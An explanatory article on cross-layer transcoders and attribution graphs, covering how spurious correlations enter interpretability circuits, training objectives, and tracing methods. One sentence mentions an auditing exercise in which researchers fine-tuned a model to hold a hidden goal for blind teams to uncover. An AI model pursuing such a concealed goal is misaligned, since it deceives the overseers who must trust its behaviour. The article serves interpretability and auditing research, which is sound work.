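# Spurious correlations in cross-layer transcoder circuits, and proxy tasks for detecting them

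## What a circuit claims and where a spurious correlation can enter

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. In one common method for language models, researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using units that people can label. They then trace how those units affect one another as the model processes a prompt, and call the resulting diagram a circuit. Because the second network is trained on data, it can learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in a particular collection of text between things that have no real bearing on each other. A second network that learns such a correlation can predict the model well and still misrepresent how the model works.

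### The model and its imitation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back, in two stages: attention moves information between positions, and then the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes one position at a time through a set of neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

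h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

So the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that this additivity lets researchers split a computation into contributions and ask which one mattered.

Neurons are poor units for such an account because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several things even when features do not outnumber neurons.

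A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover a model's features from its activations. It approximates an activation vector h as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A transcoder has almost the same parts, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires on a given input, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that strength and added to the predicted output. In a cross-layer transcoder (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate prediction with few active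 features.

In a circuit traced from such a transcoder, the nodes are mostly features and the edges are the effects of one feature on another or on the output. Ameisen and colleagues treat these diagrams as hypotheses about the original model. An edge from a feature labelled "director's name" to the output "positive" combines two hypotheses, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that the feature responds to directors' names, and the second is that the original model contains the step the edge represents.

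### Describing contents, imitating a computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argued that the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was a more radical change than he had appreciated at the time. A sparse autoencoder models representation, so its features describe a vector that already exists. If each feature has one meaning and together they add up to the vector, the description of the vector's contents is correct, though it may be awkward and make the next step of the computation hard to follow. A transcoder models computation, so it has to produce the MLP layer's output from the same input, and there can be more than one way to do that.

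Olah compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list, and the ordered list does not reveal which of them ran. Similarly, a transcoder can have features with clear single meanings and a small error on its training data, yet reach its predictions by a different mechanism from the model's. The two mechanisms may then give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs, making the circuit unreliable for predicting what the model will do there.

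The transcoder's computation can differ only so far from the model's, because it has to match the model at each MLP layer, not only at the end. Similarly, two sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program. Olah accepts this but still thinks the computations can differ enough to matter, because in a toy experiment a transcoder memorised a data point that the function it imitated did not treat specially. He asks readers to give the note the weight of a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting. The general point does not depend on the toy experiment. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a different input-output function from the model's, and would then show large errors only on a different kind of data.

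### One correlation, three different faults

In an invented example, a language model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Nine out of ten reviews in its data that name the director are positive, perhaps because people who liked a film are more likely to look up who made it. Naming a director is not praise, so the correlation is spurious. A researcher traces a circuit for one positive review and finds a strong edge from a feature labelled "director's name" to the output "positive".

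*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a real dataset with a similar set-up, ActorCorr, for studying how sentiment classifiers come to rely on actors' names. The paper takes IMDB film reviews, locates the actors with name-recognition software, estimates each actor's gender from the first name, turns the reviews into templates, and inserts chosen actors under controlled conditions.

#### Model shortcut

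Suppose the model does rely on the name. Using the correlation in its training data reduced the training error, so a director's name now pushes the output towards "positive". The edge is then correct, and a faithful circuit should show it, even if the reasoning is silly. The problem to fix is in the model or its data. Researchers naturally suspect the transcoder when an edge looks silly, but if they retrain it until the edge disappears, they discard a true finding about the model.

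The evidence that exposes a model shortcut is behavioural and requires no transcoder. The test is to remove the director's name from the review, leave every other word in place, and check whether the original model's probability of "positive" falls. The probability is a better measure than the label because a review full of superlatives will keep its positive label whatever else one removes.

#### Transcoder artefact

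Now suppose the model uses evaluative words such as "superb", "moving" or "dull" instead of the name. The name may well still be present in the residual stream, because the model represents names for other purposes. Transcoder features read from that stream, and the name is a simple predictor of what the MLP layer will write.

Suppose the MLP layer writes +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and 90% of the reviews that name the director are favourable. The average output on those reviews is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature that fires on the name and always writes 0.8 has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 on them, compared with 1 for writing nothing. It removes 64% of the error without responding to any evaluative words. Separate features for "superb", "moving" and other such words would predict better, but training penalises each active feature, so it can favour the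 name feature if the penalty is high enough. If every review that named the director were positive, the name feature could predict the output on those reviews without error, and measuring prediction error on such data could not distinguish it from the real mechanism.

A researcher can expose the artefact by deleting the name, which breaks the correlation. The feature then stops activating and the original model's output doesn't change, but the output of the replacement model, in which the transcoder stands in for the MLP layers, should shift. Negative reviews that name the director also help expose it, because the name predicts the wrong sentiment there and the transcoder's error should rise sharply.

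A researcher could add the feature's decoder direction to the original model's residual stream and check whether "positive" becomes more likely, but this would test only the part of the edge that runs from the feature to the output. "Positive" will probably become more likely whether or not the edge is an artefact, because the decoder direction carries favourable content that later layers read. The result would support that part of the edge but leave open whether anything in the model connects the director's name to that direction.

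#### Wrong label

A spurious correlation can also enter a circuit when a person labels a feature. Suppose the model treats talk of film-making craft ("camerawork", "pacing", "framing") as a sign of approval, and a transcoder feature tracks such talk. Reviewers who discuss craft usually name the director, so nearly all the passages that activate the feature most strongly contain a director's name, and a person reading them labels the feature "director's name". The feature and its edge correctly describe the model's computation, but the label leads readers to believe that the model treats a director's name as a sign of approval.

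Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made mistakes of this kind while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds two numbers. Based on examples from the dataset, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5. It actually detected inputs where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which tended to be followed by a 5. A real detector of sums ending in 5 would also have to fire for 7 + 8. They also struggled to tell features that respond to a narrow set of inputs from features that only seemed to because those inputs were so common in the dataset. They caught these mistakes by running all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature fired. Film reviews can't be listed exhaustively like this, and Ameisen and colleagues say most labels are much too coarse to capture exactly when a feature fires.

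Dunefsky and colleagues provide a milder example of the same looseness. They examined a feature in GPT-2 small whose highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and concluded that it generally fires on Polish surnames. They may be right, but "chenko" is a typically Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one, so a broader label would fit the same five tokens. In a blind test of 50 transcoder features, they judged 41 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not. Most of the features therefore made sense to a reader, but seeing a pattern in a feature's examples doesn't show that the feature responds to that pattern rather than to something that occurs with it.

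One can expose a wrong label by writing reviews that contain only one of two properties that usually occur together, either a director without talk of craft or talk of craft without a director, and recording when the feature fires. Ablating the feature in the original model will not reveal the mistake, because the edge is real. The ablation will have the predicted effect, and the wrong label will look confirmed.

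Deleting only the director's name, and recording two things, is enough to separate the clean versions of these cases:

| | Original model's output | Feature's activity | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shortcut | Less positive | Drops | The model or its data |
| Transcoder artefact | Unchanged | Drops | The transcoder |
| Wrong label | Unchanged | Unchanged | The label |

If the output changes while the feature stays active, the model uses the name through some route that does not involve this feature, and the label is wrong in this case too. The pattern in the top row shows that the name matters to the model and that the feature responds to it, but the name might still affect the output only through other components. Ruling that out requires interventions inside the original model.

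### Faithful circuits and proxy tasks

A faithful circuit takes the same steps as the original model, rather than only producing the same output. Barez and colleagues report a working standard that a circuit should be causally necessary, so that ablating it damages the behaviour, and causally sufficient, so that it reproduces the behaviour when researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits meet both conditions while staying small, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how similarly the replacement model and the original respond to perturbations.

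These tests measure effects. Their results should raise or lower our confidence in a circuit, but none of them compares the circuit with the right answer, which nobody has for a large model. Even very small networks have been hard to explain. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe work on networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as following one rotation with another. One team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

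Proxy tasks are of interest because we cannot directly check whether a circuit is faithful. A proxy task stands in for that question and has an answer we can check. (The survey also calls sparse autoencoders and transcoders "proxy models", meaning stand-in networks, which a proxy task can test.) Barez and colleagues describe a precedent from auditing, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and then asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. Because the researchers had planted the goal, they could tell which teams had succeeded and compare the teams' techniques.

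For the film reviews, a proxy task might use two small classifiers, one trained on reviews in which the director's name correlates with the positive label and the other on reviews in which the name carries no information about the label. The researcher adds and removes names to confirm that only the first classifier relies on them. The researcher then trains a transcoder on each classifier, using text that contains the correlation for both, and looks for the edge from "director's name" to "positive". The edge should appear for the first classifier. If it also appears for the second, either the edge is an artefact or the feature is mislabelled, and the researcher can tell which by checking the feature's activity on edited reviews. How well the result applies to circuits in a large model depends on how closely the small classifiers resemble that model.

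## Training a cross-layer transcoder

To train a cross-layer transcoder, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and record the vectors that enter and leave the MLP at every layer, for every token. They then adjust the transcoder's weights, which start out random, until the transcoder predicts the recorded outputs well from the recorded inputs, leaving the language model unchanged.

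The training text determines which correlations the transcoder can learn. Ameisen and colleagues used general pretraining text for an 18-layer research model and a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared how models handle five languages. They sampled activations evenly from all five so that the features would not be biased towards the dominant language. Balancing one property does not remove the other correlations in the text.

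### From the residual stream to a predicted output

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at one token position just before the MLP layer of layer ℓ, and let y(ℓ) be the vector that this MLP layer adds to the stream. The transcoder has m features at each layer. Its encoder computes their strengths in two steps:

z(ℓ) = W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)

a(ℓ) = σ(z(ℓ))

Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature, so each entry of z(ℓ) measures how far the stream points along that vector. The activation function σ sets most of these entries to zero, and the result, a(ℓ), lists the strength of each feature at layer ℓ.

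The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, written ŷ(ℓ), adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of every earlier one:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Column i of W_dec(k→ℓ) is the decoder vector that feature i of layer k writes into the prediction for layer ℓ. Each feature therefore has one encoder vector, plus one decoder vector for its own layer and one for each later layer. In a three-layer model, a feature at layer 1 has three decoder vectors and a feature at layer 3 has one. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term of the sum. Some cross-layer transcoders, including that of Harrasse and colleagues, also add bias vectors to the encoder and the decoder.

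During training, the encoder at every layer reads the original model's residual stream, which contains the real MLP layers' outputs, so a bad prediction at layer 2 doesn't affect what the features at layer 3 read. When the transcoder replaces the MLP layers, its features read a residual stream that contains its own errors, a kind of input it was not trained on.

### The two terms of the loss

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, added up over the L layers of the model:

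L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The other is a penalty on active features. Ameisen and colleagues used

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ))

Here a_i(ℓ) is the strength of feature i at layer ℓ, W_dec,i(ℓ) is the vector made by concatenating all of that feature's decoder vectors, and the double bars denote its length. The researchers choose λ, which weighs sparsity against accuracy, and c, which controls how quickly the penalty rises with a feature's strength. Without the decoder length, training could lower the penalty without changing the predictions by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder vector by the same factor.

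The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. Inputs of 0.1, 1 and 3 give about 0.1, 0.76 and 0.995. A weakly active feature therefore adds a penalty in proportion to its output, while a strongly active one adds about λ however strong it becomes. The total penalty is close to λ times L0, the number of active features. Earlier sparse autoencoders used a penalty that keeps growing with a feature's strength. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a penalty shrinks the features that training keeps.

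Because tanh levels off, the sparsity penalty for a strong feature is hardly larger when it writes to ten layers than when it writes to one. Ten separate features, one per layer, would add about 10λ to the loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the sparsity loss therefore favours solutions that miss features in the middle layers.

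In the film-review example, the size of the penalty determines whether the total loss favours the artefact. On reviews that name the director, the name feature left an error of 0.36, compared with 1 for writing nothing. Suppose that three features for evaluative words also fire on each of these reviews and together predict the output exactly. If every active feature adds the full λ to the loss, the total loss is 1 with no feature, 0.36 + λ with the name feature and 3λ with the three word features. The name feature therefore gives the lowest loss of the three options when λ is between 0.18 and 0.64. Below that range the word features give the lowest loss, and above it using no feature does.

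Many versions add a small third term for dead features, which never activate and so waste capacity. In the objective given by Harrasse and colleagues, this term pushes up the entries of z(ℓ) below a threshold, in proportion to the length of the feature's decoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories who replicated the method in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), warn that such a term can give a false impression of improvement because it can keep features active that contribute nothing useful to the computation.

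### How the activation function sets L0

Three activation functions are common. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest unchanged. JumpReLU also removes small positive numbers, by replacing every entry below a threshold with zero. The threshold is learned separately for each feature during training. TopK keeps only the k largest entries.

If four features have entries of −1, 0.2, 0.6 and 3 in z(ℓ), ReLU leaves three of them active, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves two, and TopK with k = 1 leaves only the last. If the entries on another token are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, JumpReLU leaves none active, but TopK still keeps the 0.3 because it selects the k largest entries regardless of their size.

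With ReLU or JumpReLU, researchers control L0 indirectly, by adjusting λ, training, and checking how many features end up active. With TopK, they set the number in advance. Zhuo and colleagues trained both JumpReLU and TopK transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. For JumpReLU, they used a penalty designed to reach 360 active features per token across all layers, but got 452. The JumpReLU version also had 41.2% dead features, compared with 3.0% for a TopK version with 10 active features in each layer, and its reconstruction was worse.

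Lindsey and colleagues had reached a different ranking on GPT-2, where JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders. Tuning and the choice of measure may explain the difference. Both groups report that JumpReLU needs careful tuning and that bad settings kill features, so a run with 41% dead features may reflect its settings more than the activation function. The groups also used different measures. Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through a traced circuit's features without passing through reconstruction errors. The JumpReLU transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues also scored slightly higher than per-layer TopK on this measure (0.589 against 0.577), although it had the advantage of more active features.

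TopK's weakness in a cross-layer transcoder is that it gives every layer the same quota of active features. With a quota of 10 per layer, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder left 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The average error can therefore seem acceptable even when the middle layers, which many circuits pass through, are poorly reconstructed. Zhuo and colleagues propose sharing one quota among all layers instead.

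Nobody has a principled way to choose L0. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because circuits at that level looked interpretable to them. Lindsey and colleagues advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the finished circuit should contain, then removing the extra ones after tracing.

### Why features write to later layers

Several MLP layers often build up the same feature. One layer writes a little of it into the residual stream, and the next layers read it and write more. A per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature for each of these layers, so what is really one feature appears many times in the circuit.

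Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer circuits for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. The per-layer circuit contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer circuit collapsed into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to read and less fragile, since a single missing feature in a chain of seven stops a researcher from tracing further back.

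The same example shows how the collapse can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer circuit, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another from layer to layer. None of this appeared in the cross-layer circuit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the model works this way too, the cross-layer circuit is unfaithful. The per-layer circuit can't establish whether the model does, because the per-layer transcoder is also an imitation.

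Some features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and Ameisen and colleagues report that most fall somewhere in between.

### What the extra decoders cost

A cross-layer transcoder is much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders because its features also write to later layers. In a model with 26 layers, per-layer transcoders need one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix per layer, or 52 in all. Each matrix has m × n weights, which connect m features to a stream of n numbers. A cross-layer transcoder also needs 26 encoder matrices, but its layer-1 features need 26 decoder matrices, its layer-2 features need 25, and so on down to 1. That makes 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoder matrices and 377 matrices in total, about seven times as many.

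Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. With 16,384 features per layer, a set of per-layer transcoders has about 2 billion weights in total, and a cross-layer transcoder has about 14 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for this model with 2 million features and a billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. By the same count, that transcoder would have about 67 billion weights, far more than Gemma 2 2B itself. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

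Comparing the designs at an equal number of features would be unfair to per-layer transcoders, which have fewer weights per feature. Lindsey and colleagues gave the per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 four times as many features per layer, which roughly equalises the weights in a 12-layer model. The cross-layer transcoders still generally had higher replacement scores, though the gap was not dramatic. The ordering was the same on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Ameisen and colleagues compared the designs at equal training compute and found cross-layer transcoders better on some measures and equal on others.

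Part of this lead may come from shorter paths rather than from a better account of each step. Each step of a path loses some influence to reconstruction errors, so a shorter path keeps more of it. In one pair of circuits from Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer ones, while a score based only on each node's inputs was nearly the same, 0.80 against 0.78. If the model really takes the longer path, the cross-layer transcoder scores higher partly because it leaves steps out.

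Training a cross-layer transcoder also takes a lot of storage and memory, because it has to train on all layers at once, whereas researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source training library, stores the activations as 8-bit numbers and compresses them, which reduced the storage for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, so the transcoder learns from slightly distorted activations.

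### The transcoders that exist

Anthropic trained the largest cross-layer transcoders with published figures, and they remain among the most accurate. The table compares its two largest runs from 2025 with later open work. "Error" is the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not explain, or a closely related normalised error.

| Model | Source | Features in total | L0 | Error | Training tokens |
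|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Ameisen and colleagues | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 3 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | 16 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Draye and colleagues | 1 million | below 100 | 20–30% | 0.3 billion |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | Zhuo and colleagues | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% | 3.2 billion |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, per-layer TopK | Zhuo and colleagues | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.6% | 3.2 billion |

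The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and the text differ. Within each of Anthropic's two models, accuracy improved with the number of features, and Haiku's larger transcoders also needed fewer active features per token. Draye and colleagues trained theirs in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s, so a university group could train a transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter model.

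Researchers can download several trained cross-layer transcoders instead of training their own. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* provides one for Gemma 2 2B with about 98,000 features per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but its model card lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Harrasse and colleagues released theirs with the small multilingual models they had trained, which helps researchers who want to vary both the model's training data and the transcoder's.

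### Features that match a single neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for transcoder features that copy a neuron in the model. The encoder and decoder vectors of these "neuron features" point in nearly the same directions as one neuron's input and output weights, respectively. Across 13 open per-layer transcoders, these features made up a minority of the dictionary but around half of all activations in late layers.

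Two of their tests on Gemma 3 4B suggest that the remaining features are less tied to the model. When they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting weights, most features did not recur. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. They also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. The similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real MLP layer's was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all other features together gave about 0.05. So most of the dictionary helps predict the layer's output but does little to reproduce how that output responds to small changes in the input.

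Some of the other features are still useful because they represent things that no single neuron isolates, such as particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents these things in the same way.

They extended the comparison to two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For a feature at layer ℓ whose decoder vector for layer k is d(k), they computed the share of squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

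r = Σ_{k>ℓ} ‖d(k)‖² / Σ_{k≥ℓ} ‖d(k)‖²

Features that matched no neuron generally had r above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of features whose encoders matched a neuron had r around 0.5. Features that matched a neuron more closely used their later decoders less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model, but they call the evidence preliminary.

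Establishing that would take more evidence. A feature that spread its decoder evenly over the last eight layers of Gemma 2 2B would have r = 7/8, or 0.875, so an even spread is enough to produce a value above 0.8 there. A feature that training had barely altered could have the same value if its decoder vectors started at equal length. A faithful transcoder should also show part of the link with neurons. A neuron writes only at its own layer, so a feature that copies it needs later decoders less, while a feature that represents the joint computation of several layers need not match any single neuron. Telling these explanations apart would require testing how the cross-layer features respond to changes, as the Jacobian test does for the per-layer ones.

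### What the loss leaves out

The loss measures prediction error and feature activity. It has no term comparing how the transcoder computes ŷ(ℓ) with how the model computes y(ℓ).

The real MLP layer at layer 10 computes its output from x(10), which includes whatever attention brought in from other positions at layers 2 to 10. In a cross-layer transcoder, a layer-1 feature contributes to the prediction of that output through W_dec(1→10), but its strength depends only on x(1). If the output depends on information that reached the position at layer 6, the layer-1 feature can help predict it only to the extent that x(1) correlates with that information. Features at later layers can correct the resulting errors, but each correction requires another active feature.

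Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text reduces the problem, because a correlation that holds in one kind of document may fail in another. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model and why they help. They also observe that the loss trains a transcoder to preserve information but not its geometry. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but circuits traced for addition show lookup-table features, each covering certain combinations of inputs.

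Reconstruction error is an imperfect measure even of how much a replacement layer changes the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski built an alternative to transcoders for Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons in the MLP layers and training a single linear map to adjust the result. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the model's predicted word probabilities less. They conclude that some of what a transcoder learns improves its reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

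## Tracing a circuit for one prompt

Researchers use a trained transcoder to trace circuits one prompt at a time. They pick a prompt and a token that the model might output next, find the features that pushed towards that token, find what activated those features, and continue back to the words of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. One graph covers the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D, A and G in the right places, and these feed into a "say DAG" feature and the output.

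Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, an edge from a director's name to "positive" in one film review does not show whether the model treats other names, or the same name in other reviews, the same way.

### The local replacement model

The most direct way to use the transcoder is to replace every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's prediction, while attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, this replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model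 that often picks a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original's choice. Its errors also compound from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs and attention patterns. They compute the transcoder's features from the recorded stream and subtract the predicted MLP output from the real one at each layer and token position:

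e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

They then add e(ℓ) back as a constant. Since ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ) = y(ℓ), every later activation and the final output match the original exactly. Each constant is an error node in the graph.

The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder with random weights would match just as well, with error nodes correcting its predictions. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it further away. Testing whether the local replacement model responds to a change the same way as the original model requires interventions in the original model.

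Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. In an extreme case that Ameisen and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. More of the graph is likely to end in error nodes when a prompt is unusual, including when it is written to break a correlation.

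### How to compute an edge

An edge measures how much one node directly adds to another. To make this measure well defined, researchers have to remove the parts of the model where effects are not additive.

Attention is one of those parts. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and gives each position a weight. The head then copies information from each position through a fixed matrix, scaled by these weights, which are called the attention pattern. If researchers freeze the weights at their recorded values, only the copying remains, so doubling what a feature writes at one position doubles what arrives at another. The model also divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a component reads it, and researchers freeze this divisor too.

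The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two features. The weight adds up everything the source writes before the target reads:

w(s→t) = Σ_k d_s(k)ᵀ J(k) e_t

Here k runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's, d_s(k) is the source's decoder vector for layer k, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(k) combines all the frozen routes from the source's position after layer k to the target's input, whether they stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads.

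Suppose a source feature has strength 2 and the target is at a later position. One unit of the source's output would add 0.5 to the target's input if an attention head copied it at full weight, but the head gives the source's position a weight of 0.6. The linear weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the target's other edges are 0.9 and −0.2, its total input is 1.3. In a transcoder without bias vectors, a target's incoming edges add up exactly to its activation function's input.

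*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that traces circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one target, and repeating the pass for each feature and output builds the graph.

The last edges lead to a logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Probabilities depend on differences between logits, so a node can have a large edge to the chosen token's logit without affecting which token the model chooses. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", features for "sport" raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports together. Features for Jordan lead to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Hanna and colleagues' library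 can trace from the difference between two logits, and for a review classifier the natural difference to use would be "positive" minus "negative".

### What the frozen parts hide

With the attention pattern frozen, the graph can show which information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Models often do this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains only edges from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output.

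Ameisen and colleagues had the same trouble with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Haiku correctly answered "B", but the graph attributed this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They looked further and found three features that seem to fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They say such cases are common and the graphs for them are essentially useless.

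In the film-review example, frozen attention could conceal a model shortcut. A director's name might make a head attend more to the superlatives in a review and less to the complaints. The name would then raise the probability of "positive", but the graph would show edges only from the superlatives, and a researcher could conclude that the model ignores the name. Deleting the name and rerunning the original model would reveal the effect. A similar omission may explain why "National" has almost no influence on the output in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

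The residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth lets a model suppress old information without erasing it. A layer that writes at a larger magnitude also raises the normalization divisor, which shrinks everything already in the stream. An attribution graph has no edge for this effect because it treats the divisors as frozen.

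The graph also leaves out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits that part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". If a director's name had its effect by suppressing a feature for criticism, a researcher would need to compare a similar pair of reviews to notice it.

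### Adding attention to the graph

Researchers have also begun to trace attention. An attention weight depends on both a query and a key, so its causes are pairs of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 pairs to consider. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case examining any one of them alone would be misleading. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs.

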